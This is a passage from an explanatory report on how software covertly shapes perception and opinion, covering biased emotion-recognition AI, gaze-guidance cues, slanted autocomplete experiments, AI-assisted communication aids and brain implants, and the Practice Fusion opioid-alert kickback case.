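Both the label and the actual source of the answers mattered. People deferred to human answers labelled as AI about as often as to the real AI, so the label had a large effect on immediate deference. The drift in people's first answers depended more clearly on whether the answers they were shown came from the network, although the label also contributed as the blocks went on. A truthful "this is AI" label made people learn more of the bias here, even though such labels are often proposed as protection against hidden influence.

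### What participants noticed

Glickman and Sharot tested awareness in a different task, unrelated to emotion. They showed 120 people a cloud of moving dots and asked what percentage were moving to the right. Participants worked with three simple programs in turn. One was always correct, one gave answers about 25 percentage points too high on average, and one was wrong by a similar amount but could be too high or too low. On every trial, people gave their own estimate before they saw the program's.

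With the biased program, participants' average error in the rightward direction rose from 0.6 points to 2.7. With the accurate program, the average size of their errors fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. In follow-up experiments where people used only one program for longer, the biased program shifted estimates by 5.0 points and the accurate one reduced errors by 3.6. An emotion-reading aid for a child relies on the same kind of learning, so it could plausibly teach the child to read faces well or badly, depending on how accurate its labels are.

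At the end, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much each program had influenced them. They thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one (d = 0.57), but the researchers calculated that the two effects were equally large. This suggests that people underestimated the biased program's influence, not that they were unaware of it. The comparison is somewhat fragile because it depends on how the researchers put a change in bias and a change in accuracy on a common scale. Participants may also have taken "influenced" to mean how much they chose to rely on a program, in which case a lower rating for one they distrusted would be reasonable.

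A third experiment used a widely available AI system, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When the researchers asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed White men. Fifty people picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces, before and after viewing these images in sets of three, with each set shown for 1.5 seconds. They chose White men 32% of the time before and 38% after, while the choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns did not change reliably. However, the judgement was about occupation, and participants knew that an AI had made the images.

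Glickman and Sharot describe a feedback loop in which small errors grow. Their experiments show only one cycle of this loop, because they did not train a new network on the more biased answers and repeat the process. They also do not establish how long the learned bias lasts. Research on medical classification, which falls under clinical software, has followed people after the advice stopped.

### Software built to slant an impression

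The bias in Glickman and Sharot's network came from its training data, but Futami, Yanase and colleagues (2022) deliberately built one into the prototype they describe in *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer*. The prototype ran emotion-recognition software on a video, rescaled the result to fit a range the researchers had chosen, and displayed it beside the person's face as a score from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive). It did not alter the face itself, unlike the software in the video-date experiment.

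In the first of three studies, 44 Japanese students watched a 30-second clip of a politician angrily criticising an opponent in parliament. They rated her emotions, facial expressions, and words and actions from 1 to 10, then watched the clip again with a score beside her. One group saw scores between 0 and 10, and the other saw scores between 40 and 60. Afterwards, the group that saw the low scores rated her more negatively than the other group. But neither group's ratings changed reliably between viewings, which suggests a small effect.

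In the second study, 36 students watched a cheerful runner. Scores of 40 to 60 made him seem less positive than on the first viewing, while scores above 90 had no reliable effect, perhaps because students had already rated his emotions at 8.4 out of 10. In the third, 17 students watched a job interviewer with a neutral expression. All of them saw flattering scores, and they rated him more positively than on the first viewing. This study had no comparison group, so seeing him a second time could explain the rise.

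The statistics also seem to overstate the strength of the evidence. In the first study, 44 students answered three questions on two occasions, giving 264 answers. The reported test has 264 degrees of freedom, as if each answer had come from a different person. Treating several answers from one student as independent can make a weak effect look reliable.

Futami and colleagues call the change unconscious, but they report no awareness check. The students could see the score, and the researchers had told them that a machine-learning AI produced it. A student who consciously decided that the score was probably right would give the same ratings as one whose perception had changed without their knowledge. The students may also have guessed what the experiment was about, since they answered the same questions about the same clip with only the score added. They could not see, however, that the researchers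 had skewed the score.

The effect on ratings of the person's words and actions is still interesting because the software claimed to measure only emotion. Futami and colleagues suggest that a nervous job applicant could use such a display to see an interviewer as friendlier. They also list cases where it would do harm, such as by hiding another person's annoyance until the situation gets worse. The applicant might feel calmer and perform better, or might keep telling a story after the interviewer had lost interest.

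### Guiding the eye

Software can also affect a judgement by changing where someone looks. Reynold Bailey, Ann McNamara and Cindy Grimm devised a technique for this called subtle gaze direction. It exploits the fact that people see fine detail only in a small central area, about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length, and use their blurrier peripheral vision to notice where to look next. The software slightly changes the brightness or colour warmth of a spot in the viewer's peripheral vision, and the eye moves towards it. An eye tracker detects the movement, and the software removes the change before the eye arrives, so the viewer looks directly at an unaltered picture.

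Sridharan, Bailey and colleagues (2012), in *Subtle Gaze Manipulation for Improved Mammography Training*, used the technique to guide novices along the path that an expert radiologist's eyes had taken across breast X-rays. Live Science's *Mammogram Readers Could Take a Cue from Film-Making* gives results for 20 novices in four groups. Those who worked without guidance were right 52% of the time, and those the software guided at random were right 54% of the time. Guidance along the expert's path raised accuracy to 65%, and guidance straight to suspicious areas raised it to 69%. The random group's result shows that moving the eyes around the image was not enough to produce these gains. The estimates are imprecise because each group had only a few novices.

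Grimm told Live Science that most participants did not notice anything unusual about the images or realise that the software was guiding them. This was an informal remark, not a reported awareness check, but it fits the design. Washington University in St. Louis' *Visual nudge improves accuracy of mammogram readings* reports that the benefit continued after the guidance stopped, although the training was brief and the researchers did not know whether the benefit would last. *Impact of Subtle Gaze Direction on Short-Term Spatial Information Recall*, by Bailey, Costello and colleagues, found that people remembered the number and location of targets more accurately after the software had guided their gaze.

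The two successful forms of guidance in the mammography study relied on a real expert or on known abnormalities. Grimm suggests that, in routine use, tumour-recognition software could choose the places instead, to make sure that a radiologist looked at every spot it flagged. But the software would sometimes be wrong. A radiologist who sees an arrow on an image can decide that the software is mistaken, but if it guides their eyes without their noticing, they may take its choice for their own trained instinct.

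Maquiling, Li and Kasneci (2024), in *Imperceptible Gaze Guidance Through Ocularity in Virtual Reality*, tested the effect of a cue that points to the wrong place. Participants wore a headset and searched a grid of 660 bars for the one that tilted differently. To cue a bar, the researchers changed which eye could see it, for example by showing it to the left eye and all the others to the right. The brain combines the two images, so the cued bar should look much like the rest, but early visual processing still seems to treat it as unusual.

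When the researchers marked the right bar in this way, the 15 participants whose data they analysed took 2.7 seconds on average and were correct 96% of the time. When they marked a wrong bar on the other side of the grid, participants looked towards that side first in 80% of trials, even though they knew exactly what they were looking for. Accuracy fell to 71%. In a related version where both eyes saw the marked bar and only one eye saw the others, a misleading mark lengthened the search to 4.8 seconds.

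"Imperceptible" is too strong a description of this cue. Maquiling and colleagues asked only for optional written comments, and some participants wrote that an item had "stood out", so they had noticed something, even if they may not have known why. The cue had no reliable effect when only one eye saw the marked bar and both eyes saw the others, possibly because people avoided a bar that seemed to shimmer. The grid was far simpler than a room or a medical image, and participants could not change their view by moving their heads.

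Tosa, Hattori and colleagues (2024), in *ChromaGazer*, alternated colours more than about 25 times a second, so that the eye blends them into one. They looked for a setting at which an area attracts the eye without visibly flickering, and reported that it guided people's gaze in natural images. But they defined this setting as one where people say the area looks different from a solid colour, so someone looking for it can see it. The strength at which half the participants saw a difference fell by more than 40% as the test circle grew from 60 to 100 millimetres across, so a cue that is invisible on a small button might be obvious on a large one.

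A system could deal with this by monitoring the user and adjusting itself. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) built one for redirection, in which a virtual-reality headset shows a movement slightly different from the one the user is making (*Modeling the Impact of Visual Stimuli on Redirection Noticeability with Gaze Behavior*). Their model uses the person's gaze to predict whether they will notice the mismatch. In one example, when an opponent in a game retreats and the player has less to distract them, the system reduces the mismatch to keep it hidden.

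The system in that game isn't used to sell anything, but it does run part of Rosenberg's control loop, with the goal of remaining unnoticed. Subtle gaze direction similarly uses an eye tracker to remove the cue before the viewer can inspect it. In both cases the sensor helps hide the influence, a use that gets less attention than the use of sensors to find out what persuades someone.

### Hearing aids that choose a voice

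A hearing aid that amplified everything equally would make a noisy restaurant louder without making the conversation clearer. Many hearing aids therefore favour sound from in front of the wearer, and newer designs use neural networks to separate speech from background noise. A device that can separate speakers also needs a rule for choosing between them, such as favouring the nearest voice, the loudest one, or whoever the wearer is facing.

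Any such rule affects whom the wearer pays attention to. Suppose a woman is having dinner with her talkative son and her quiet sister, and her hearing aid favours the louder voice. She may come away thinking her sister had little to say. She knows the device filters sound, and she wants it to, but she may not know which rule it follows or what it removed. If she relies on the device to hear speech at all, she can't easily check by taking it out.

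This effect is inferred from the device's design and has not been measured, and the gaze experiments are only a rough guide to how strong it might be. Someone who looks at the wrong bar can still see the right one, and most of Maquiling and colleagues' participants eventually found it, but a listener can't search for a voice that the device has made inaudible. On the other hand, the sister can repeat herself or touch the woman's arm to get her attention.

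To test the effect, researchers could record a conversation between equally talkative people, randomly vary whom the hearing aid amplifies, and ask wearers who contributed most and whom they agreed with. They would also need to ask what wearers thought the device was doing. Measuring how many words wearers understand would not detect this effect, because a device could score well by making one speaker clear and filtering out the others.

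### From misreading a face to caring less

Software that distorts people's reading of emotions may not make them less empathetic in every sense of the word. Recognising that someone is sad is a judgement, often called cognitive empathy. Feeling some of their sadness is affective empathy, and wanting things to go better for them is concern. A con artist may recognise fear accurately and use it against the victim. A father may mistake his daughter's tiredness for sadness and still care about her deeply.

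Glickman and Sharot measured only the first of these. Their participants classified strangers' faces as more sad or more happy, and had no chance to comfort anyone. The bias they learned might increase concern, if people respond more kindly to someone who looks sad. Futami and colleagues measured impressions, which are a little closer to feelings, but a student who thinks a politician seems less angry does not necessarily care more or less about her. The one clear gain in the autism trial was on a scale of everyday social skills, which doesn't measure how much a child cares about other people. A child who has trouble reading a frown may be very upset to learn that a friend is unhappy.

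A more limited version of the claim seems plausible. People often help because they notice that someone needs it, so a wearer whose glasses keep labelling pain as calm will miss chances to help. That would be a serious harm, especially to a patient whose carer wears the glasses. But the carer could still care just as much, and should respond once the glasses label the pain correctly or the patient says "this hurts". If the glasses had reduced the carer's concern, the carer would respond less even after learning about the pain.

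An experiment could test whether slanted emotion labels affect only people's recognition of distress or also their concern about it. Participants would wear glasses that gave either accurate or slanted labels for several weeks, then take them off and meet someone who described their distress in words. If the people given slanted labels offered just as much help as the others, the glasses would have affected recognition alone. Some chatbot research comes closer to measuring concern because it measures people's willingness to make amends after a quarrel, but those chatbots give opinions about the user's behaviour rather than label faces.

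## Predictive text and communication aids that speak for the user

Predictive text affects what people say, while emotion-reading glasses and hearing aids affect what their wearers take in. It saves a phone user a few seconds on an email, but someone who types with their eyes may need it to take part in a conversation at all.

### How software proposes the next words

A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next, given the words so far. After "Could you open the", it might give "window" 30%, "door" 25% and "curtains" 4%. The software adds one of the likelier words to the text and repeats the calculation until it has a phrase to offer. *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024) explains that older predictive keyboards typically use no more than four preceding words. A large language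 model can use hundreds, including what the other person in the conversation has just said.

Predictive text suggests likely words, which are not always the ones the user intends. The probabilities depend on the model's training text and on any instructions its operator adds. Either can favour one opinion over another, but the user sees only a fluent suggestion.

A fast typist loses little time by ignoring a poor suggestion. People ordinarily speak 125 to 185 words a minute, while users of communication aids usually compose 12 to 18, according to Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2025) in *I, Robot?*. People who type by looking at letters on a screen usually manage fewer than ten. In a test of one eye-controlled aid, *Thrivaad* reports that typing "fever" took 44 seconds letter by letter and 10 with word prediction. Rejecting a suggestion can therefore add half a minute of work for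 a user of this aid while the listener waits.

### Slanted suggestions and the writer's opinions

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether slanted suggestions change the writer's opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The others used an editor connected to GPT-3, an early large language model, which offered to continue their text whenever they paused. The researchers secretly inserted an instruction before the text, telling the model to explain why social media is good or, for a second group, why it is bad. They added a similar instruction just before the latest sentence because the model otherwise tended to follow the opinion the writer had already expressed.

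People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in a given sentence that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45% said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved answers the other way by about as much (d = 0.19). The effects were small, but they came from a single task of about six minutes.

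Few participants seemed to notice the slant. Among those whose own opinion matched the assistant's, 10% disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", compared with 30% of those whose opinion it contradicted. These figures may undercount the people who noticed, because the question asked about balance and reasonableness together, and a writer could find one-sided suggestions reasonable. The researchers also asked about earlier opinions only at the end, when the assistant had already slightly affected the answers.

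Several of the same researchers then ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total, which *Science Advances* published in March 2026. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) found that attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote unaided, some received suggestions that favoured the tests, and some read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing.

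On a five-point scale, participants who received the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than a list of arguments, so the AI did more than supply information. Attitudes shifted even among the participants, about 30%, who accepted none of the suggested words.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier, which fixed the weakness in the 2023 study. People who received slanted suggestions moved towards the AI's position, and the control group did not. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters of the people with AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

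Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected a warning to help. They told some participants about the bias before the task and others immediately after it, but neither message reduced the shift. They could have missed a small benefit because they divided the participants among four topics and several conditions. Still, a general notice that the software may be biased, the cheapest remedy a company could offer, failed in its only direct test.

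Nobody yet knows whether these shifts last, or whether they grow when someone uses the same assistant every day. The two papers also share four authors, so an experiment by an independent group would strengthen the evidence.

### Why writers feel in control

Williams-Ceci suggested three explanations to Dolan. People might adjust their attitudes to agree with what they had written, to avoid the discomfort of inconsistency. They might infer their opinion from their own text, as speakers in the voice experiments seemed to infer their mood from their own voice. Or the suggestions might bring one side's arguments to mind. This last explanation would most easily account for why the attitudes of people who accepted no suggestions also shifted.

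It is a little surprising that the warnings failed if people were inferring their opinions from their text. In the voice experiments, the happy voice had no detectable effect on the positivity ratings of people who noticed something wrong. But nobody in those experiments had chosen the altered voice. A writer who chooses a sentence by pressing a key to accept it may treat it as their own even after a warning.

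In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) gave 19 people a writing assistant with slanted suggestions, then played back each session and asked what the writer had been thinking. Many had paused to think of an argument, and the assistant had suggested one before they finished thinking. They then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of what they thought about the topic. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Another read the suggestions carefully for four sentences, came to trust them, and began accepting them without reading to the end.

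Most users felt in control throughout because they could reject or edit any suggestion, but the assistant had already selected the ideas they were accepting or rejecting. Some who disliked a suggestion spent their next sentence arguing against it, so the suggestion still determined what they wrote about.

Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. The odds that a topic appeared in an essay were about four times as high when the participant had seen at least one suggestion on it. When the researchers counted only words that participants had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. Some of this association probably runs in the other direction, because an assistant that continues a sentence about loneliness will suggest more about loneliness. That problem doesn't affect the comparison between the favourable and critical assistants, because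 the researchers assigned them at random, and participants' topics differed between those two groups too.

The participants saved little time in return. On average, they took 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people who wrote unaided, apparently because they spent much of the time reading suggestions. A person who needs four seconds to select a letter could save much more time by accepting suggestions.

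### Keystrokes saved and wording given up

Cai and colleagues built SpeakFaster, which lets the user type only the first letter of each word. A language model expands the initials into full phrases based on the conversation so far and shows the five most likely. If none is right, the user can spell out part of a word or ask for alternatives to a single wrong word, so they can always say exactly what they meant.

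One of the paper's examples is "I saw him play in the bedroom", for which the user types the initials "ishpitb". If the intended phrase is on the list of suggested phrases, the user can have it spoken aloud with one more selection. If the closest phrase ends in "backyard" instead, the user selects the phrase, selects the wrong word, chooses "bedroom" from a list of alternatives, and then selects the speak button.

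| What the user does | Selections | Last word the listener hears |
|---|---|---|
| Types every letter and space, then speaks | 30 | bedroom |
| Types initials and finds the intended phrase | 8 | bedroom |
| Types initials and settles for the near miss | 8 | backyard |
| Types initials and corrects the near miss | 11 | bedroom |

*Thrivaad* reports four to five seconds per English letter. At that rate, typing the whole phrase would take more than two minutes, and settling for "backyard" would take about 35 seconds. Correcting it to "bedroom" would add 12 to 15 seconds. Even with the correction, the user saves 19 selections out of 30, so the system doesn't force anyone to give up the word they wanted, but keeping it takes longer than accepting the prediction.

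Most people would make that extra effort to avoid saying something false, but a change in tone is easier to accept. Suppose a woman wants to tell her brother, "That was really cruel." The same initials fit "That was really careless", and if the model ranks the milder phrase higher, she may decide it is close enough. Her brother then apologises for being careless. SpeakFaster also uses each spoken phrase as context for later predictions, so the milder word could affect what it suggests next.

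Cai and colleagues measured potential keystroke savings by simulating an ideal user who continued until the exact phrase appeared. On short dialogue turns, this user saved 66% of keystrokes, compared with 48% for a conventional predictive keyboard. With the earlier conversation as context, the words' initials alone were enough for about two-thirds of the turns. Because the simulated user never accepts an inexact phrase, the results can't show how often a tired person would accept one.

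Two people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis who typed with their eyes entered text 29% to 60% faster with SpeakFaster than with their usual kind of text prediction. Nineteen people who did not use communication aids tried a phone version and typed at about the same speed as with a conventional keyboard, though they made fewer keystrokes. SpeakFaster therefore seems to help mainly people for whom each keystroke is slow, and corrections also take these people more time and effort.

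### One user's experience with his own model

*Aging Up AAC* (2024) describes users of communication aids as "enthusiastic but cautious" about language models, and cites their concern that these models could undermine autonomy. Weinberg and colleagues describe similar concerns in earlier research. Stephanie Valencia and colleagues found that users worried about seeming lazy or inauthentic if they relied on generated replies. In another study, some users willingly gave up some authorship to make a comment before the conversation moved on, while others feared that AI could change how they saw themselves.

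Tobias Weinberg tried to reduce these problems by training a model on his own words. He has used communication aids for over a decade and usually types on his phone, then shows people the screen. He collected 19,764 of his messages over seven months, trained a version of GPT-4.1-mini on them, and used it for three months in 2025. The model offered a continuation after almost every word, and he could accept all of it or only the part up to a word he chose.

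He accepted suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages, or about 2%, and rated his control over his voice at 3.94 out of 5 on average. When he explained his research at meetings, the suggestions helped him say more with less effort. The model completed one sentence with an accurate detail that he had not planned to mention, and he kept it. On other days the suggestions were mostly a nuisance. They were little help when he was fixing a friend's code, and he rejected all 130 that the model made during a couple of hours at an airport.

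He also came to feel that the model was "subtly steering dialogue in specific directions", towards familiar patterns and vocabulary. The influence wasn't fully hidden, because he noticed it, but he was a researcher looking for this kind of effect. His low acceptance rate may not be typical of other users, because he typed about 31 words a minute without suggestions, so rejecting one slowed him far less than it would slow someone typing with their eyes.

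Training the model on his own words did not fully preserve his voice either. Because he knew the app was storing his conversations, he swore less, held back dark jokes, and once went back to an ordinary notes app to complain about a neighbour. The researchers then filtered out another 269 messages, partly because he did not trust the model to swear or joke at the right moment. The model therefore learned from messages that were politer than his usual speech, and its suggestions made that politer style the easiest for him to use. It also brought up his religious background in introductions and small talk where it didn't belong.

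His listeners also became unsure which words were his. They could see suggestions appear while he typed and sometimes mistook them for his words before he had accepted them. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." Weinberg and colleagues cite research on an "AI ghostwriter effect", in which people do not feel that generated text is theirs but still present themselves as its author. People felt more ownership mainly when they had more influence over the text, and personalisation alone did not solve the problem.

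### When a brain implant needs a language model

A speech brain-computer interface records brain activity while a person who cannot speak clearly tries to talk. Software first estimates which speech sounds the person is attempting. The recordings are noisy, so several words may fit them, and a language model helps choose the word that also makes sense in the sentence. A common way to combine the two is

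score = (fit to the brain signal) × (probability of the word in context)^α,

where the designer sets α to control how much weight the language model gets.

Suppose a man tries to say "I feel bitter today", and the brain signal fits "bitter" 1.5 times as well as "better". If the language model gives "better" 30 times the probability of "bitter" after "I feel" and α is 1, the combined score favors "better" by 30 to 1.5, or 20 to 1, and the device says "I feel better today". With these invented numbers, the device would choose "bitter" only if α were below about 0.12.

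Most such corrections help, because the device would produce many more wrong words without the language model. But the model's mistakes tend towards what people usually say, so the user is most likely to lose an unusual word, a name or an unexpected complaint. Unlike someone choosing from a list, he may never see the alternative. He can still object if he sees or hears the result and has a quick way to cancel it.

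Simpler aids also combine prediction and correction. *Text Typing Using Blink-to-Alphabet Tree for Patients with Neuro-Locomotor Disabilities* describes a blink-typing system in which a large language model speeds up typing and corrects spelling, spacing and capital letters. Changing "tirde" to "tired" is safe enough, but the software has no sure way to tell such a typo from a deliberate odd spelling or a private joke, which is not safe to correct.

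A chatbot connected to a brain implant can write the user's whole reply. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* (2025) describes a volunteer who cannot speak and has a Neuralink implant, which records his brain activity but does not stimulate it. He uses the implant with the chatbot Grok, which suggests and drafts replies. He can produce synthetic speech at normal conversational speed, which is too fast for him to be composing every sentence letter by letter.

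Nita Farahany, an ethicist at Duke University, expects a chatbot that mediates all of a person's communication to have an outsized influence on what they say, and eventually on who they are. Her prediction fits the autocomplete experiments, but Scientific American reports no measurement of how often the volunteer edits a draft or whether his opinions have changed. Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, describes an adjustable trade-off between agency and speed. He asks whether users who give up some control will feel that an action isn't theirs, or come to feel that they wanted it all along. The second outcome would be much harder to detect by asking them.

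### Whether faster speech gives people more autonomy

Many users would say that silence threatens their autonomy more than suggested words do. A person who communicates at ten words a minute can spend a minute on a reply, only to find that the others have changed the subject. Some users prepare what they want to say, but Cai and colleagues point out that this sacrifices spontaneity. Listeners also interrupt, guess the ending or answer for the user. A user who can finish a sentence in time has more control over the conversation, even if software suggested some of the words.

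This is a strong argument against keeping language models out of communication aids. It also shows that software isn't altering a previously unaided voice, because slow typists already compose some of what they say with other people. Tom Griffiths and colleagues, whom Weinberg and colleagues cite, warn that language models could reduce the opportunities to do this. Losing them would matter, because a friend who guesses wrongly can see the user frown and try again.

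Users' need for speed doesn't justify slanted suggestions, though. They gain nothing when the fastest sentence to produce also favours a company, a political opinion or a more agreeable mood. Measuring words per minute won't reveal this slant, because a device can score well by quickly producing opinions the user doesn't hold.

No known experiment has tested whether slanted suggestions shift the attitudes of people who use communication aids. The autocomplete experiments recruited people online to write short essays on public issues, and the effect could be larger or smaller in daily conversation. People who use communication aids see more suggestions, and refusing them takes more effort. But many have spent years defending their own way of speaking, and may be harder to influence than online participants paid a small amount to write five sentences.

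### What designers could change

Bhat and colleagues recommend that software offer several different suggestions, because a single polished completion can feel like the default. They would also like the interface to show how each option would change the text. The options need to differ in substance. SpeakFaster's five phrases all fit the same initials, and five polite versions of one opinion would give the user very little choice. More options also take longer to read, which is a real drawback for people who type with their eyes. A designer could keep quick completions for sentences whose direction is already clear and use a sidebar for suggestions that introduce a new idea.

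A personal vocabulary can make suggestions sound more like the user. Weinberg's model mixed English with Argentine Spanish as he does, which a generic model would probably have got wrong. But his experience shows that a personal model can also preserve an edited version of someone's past. He and his colleagues propose several smaller models for different parts of a person's life, which would keep learning and remain under the user's control. They also suggest letting the user supply keywords that the software must build from. This seems more likely to protect against slant, because the user provides the idea before seeing any suggestions. The model could still soften the wording around it.

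Designers could also mark AI text visibly, for example with a different colour during composition, to remind users which words they typed and which they accepted. This may help only modestly, since the warnings failed and people in the face experiments learned more bias from answers labelled as coming from AI. But a mark beside a particular phrase is more specific than a general warning, and Williams-Ceci has wondered whether help at the moment of writing would work better. Researchers have not yet tested any of these designs in the way they tested the warnings.

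Marking the words for listeners is harder to justify as a general rule. Listeners may have good reason to know when a chatbot wrote an entire answer, much as patients may want to know when software drafted their doctor's message. But if a device marks every completed word, people may start doubting sentences that the user meant exactly, as Weinberg's friend did. The colour could appear only on the user's side of the screen, and the user could turn on a separate signal for replies they did not write.

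## Clinical decision software that changes what doctors do

Doctors have more reason than most people to question a computer's suggestions, because they have medical training, are legally responsible for what they prescribe, and can usually examine the patient. But they are short of time, and clinical decision support (software that gives them alerts, predictions or recommendations about a patient) looks much the same whether or not somebody has paid to influence it.

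### The opioid maker's pain alert

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave away medical records software that tens of thousands of U.S. healthcare providers used. Part of its income came from drug makers, who paid it to build alerts into the software. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), Practice Fusion admitted taking money from an opioid maker for an alert meant to increase opioid prescriptions. The document calls the opioid maker "Pharma Co. X". Reuters identified it as Purdue Pharma, according to ICD10monitor's *EHR vendor Settles Landmark Case Alleging Acceptance of Kickbacks from Pharma Company*.

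Purdue and Practice Fusion began talking in 2013, and their early ideas included a tool to check whether patients were at risk of abusing opioids, which they dropped. By 2015 Purdue was worried that doctors were prescribing lower doses because of public alarm about opioids, and Practice Fusion advertised its software as a way to "influence provider behavior". The alert would target patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous than Purdue's extended-release products but less profitable for it. Practice Fusion's staff estimated that the alert would bring in 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. One employee told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person.

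Purdue agreed in March 2016 to pay about $960,000. The contract promised that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of any Purdue product. Meanwhile, Purdue's marketers reviewed drafts of the alert and asked for changes. At their request, Practice Fusion added extended-release opioids to the list of treatments. Its chief medical officer approved the change despite having no experience treating pain or prescribing these drugs.

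### What doctors saw

The software went live in July 2016 with three alerts. The first encouraged doctors to record a pain score from 0 to 10. The second suggested a questionnaire about how bad the pain was and how it affected the patient's life, if the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months or had been diagnosed with chronic pain. The third told the doctor to make a follow-up plan and offered a menu of nine entries, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and referral to a specialist. Another entry was opioid therapy, with short-acting and extended-release drugs in brackets.

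The menu listed its options alphabetically and named no brand, so it did not look like a sales pitch. But it was slanted in which options it presented as reasonable for a patient. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had published guidelines that March, and staff at both companies had read them. The guidelines advised doctors to start with immediate-release opioids and to consider extended-release ones only for severe, continuous pain in patients who had already taken immediate-release opioids daily for at least a week. The alert offered extended-release opioids to patients with milder pain and to patients who had never taken an opioid. The companies had copied most of the other options from a medical journal article about opioid abuse but left out its precautions, such as screening patients for addiction.

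Doctors could not see the payment, the marketers' edits or the sales forecast. Each step also looked like good practice, since doctors should ask about pain and plan how to treat it. The case closely fits Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation because the influence was intentional and hidden, and exploited doctors' trust in a routine reminder.

Practice Fusion's alert followed fixed rules (a threshold, a time window and a list) and learned nothing about the doctors who used it, so it was not AI in the current sense. Rosenberg's control loop existed only in a slow, human form, with Practice Fusion's staff tracking prescriptions and reporting the trend to the client.

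In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. About $26 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture, in the first criminal case against a health-record software vendor. The rest settled civil claims, some of which concerned 13 other alerts sponsored by drug companies. Practice Fusion did not admit those claims, and no court ruled on them. The company also had to hire an independent organisation to approve any future sponsored alert. Two years later, prosecutors alleged that it had given this organisation too little access to information and had not replaced it when it resigned. Practice Fusion denied this but paid a further $200,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations* (2022).

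### Whether the alert changed prescribing

The alert appeared about 230 million times before Practice Fusion removed it in spring 2019. The company admitted that providers who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. This is limited evidence that the alert changed prescribing, because the software showed it for patients in pain, and doctors with many such patients would have seen it more often and prescribed more opioids anyway.

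*The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision* (Li and Zhou, 2025) makes a better comparison, between 5,401 doctors who had adopted Practice Fusion's software before the alert existed and about 52,000 doctors in the same areas and specialties who used other software. It covers their prescriptions for patients on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people. The table gives the average number of claims per doctor per year for long-acting opioids, the category that includes Purdue's products.

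| Period | Practice Fusion doctors | Comparison doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015, before the alert | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| 2016–2018, alert introduced | 13.7 | 13.9 |
| 2019–2021, alert removed | 9.5 | 8.7 |

Opioid prescribing fell in both groups as the rules tightened, but less among doctors who used Practice Fusion. After adjusting for differences between doctors, areas and patients, Li and Zhou estimate that these doctors made 5.9% more claims than expected while the alert was running, or roughly 0.8 more per doctor each year. Nobody could have detected such a small change by reviewing a single prescription.

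The difference then grew to 11.6% in the period after the alert. Some patients may have become dependent and kept asking for the drugs, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Practice Fusion doctors were prescribing long-acting opioids to more patients rather than supplying more to each patient, and the effect was about as large among doctors who had moved to a new city, where most of their patients would have been new. Li and Zhou conclude that the alert had changed doctors' habits.

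The evidence comes from a working paper, and the data do not show which doctors saw the alert or what they chose from the menu. The estimate also depends on the assumption that the two groups would have followed similar trends without the alert. The result survives moderate violations of this assumption, but it is no longer significant at the 5% level if the groups drifted apart after 2016 by as much as their largest single-year drift before then. However, short-acting opioid prescriptions did not rise, which is what one would expect if the alert was responsible, rather than doctors becoming more relaxed about opioids in general.

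State limits on opioid prescribing did not noticeably reduce the lasting effect, but the effect was smaller in states where the 2020 settlement had attracted more public attention. This is more encouraging than the experiments on slanted writing assistants, in which a warning about bias made no difference. News that a company took money for a specific alert may work better than a notice that software can be biased, although states with more interest in the case could also have differed in other ways.

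### AI assistants paid for by advertising

Drug companies now help pay for much more capable clinical software. OpenEvidence, founded in 2022, offers doctors a free AI assistant that searches medical journals and guidelines and writes answers to their questions. The company makes its money by selling advertisements to drug companies, according to MedCity News (2026). eWeek's *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation* describes the advertisements as short videos.

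About 65% of US doctors were using OpenEvidence by April 2026, according to an NBC News report relayed by SoylentNews. Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that later that year doctors asked it more than 42 million questions in one month, and that the company expected $400 million to $500 million in annual advertising revenue.

OpenEvidence (2024) states that its advertising and answering systems are "fully unconnected", that advertisers will never be able to influence an answer, and that it will label advertisements clearly. If this is true, OpenEvidence differs from Practice Fusion in the most important respect, because Practice Fusion's client helped write the medical content. But the policy is only the company's own description, and the company can change it at any time. The policy also permits "native advertisements", which usually means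 advertisements styled to resemble the content around them.

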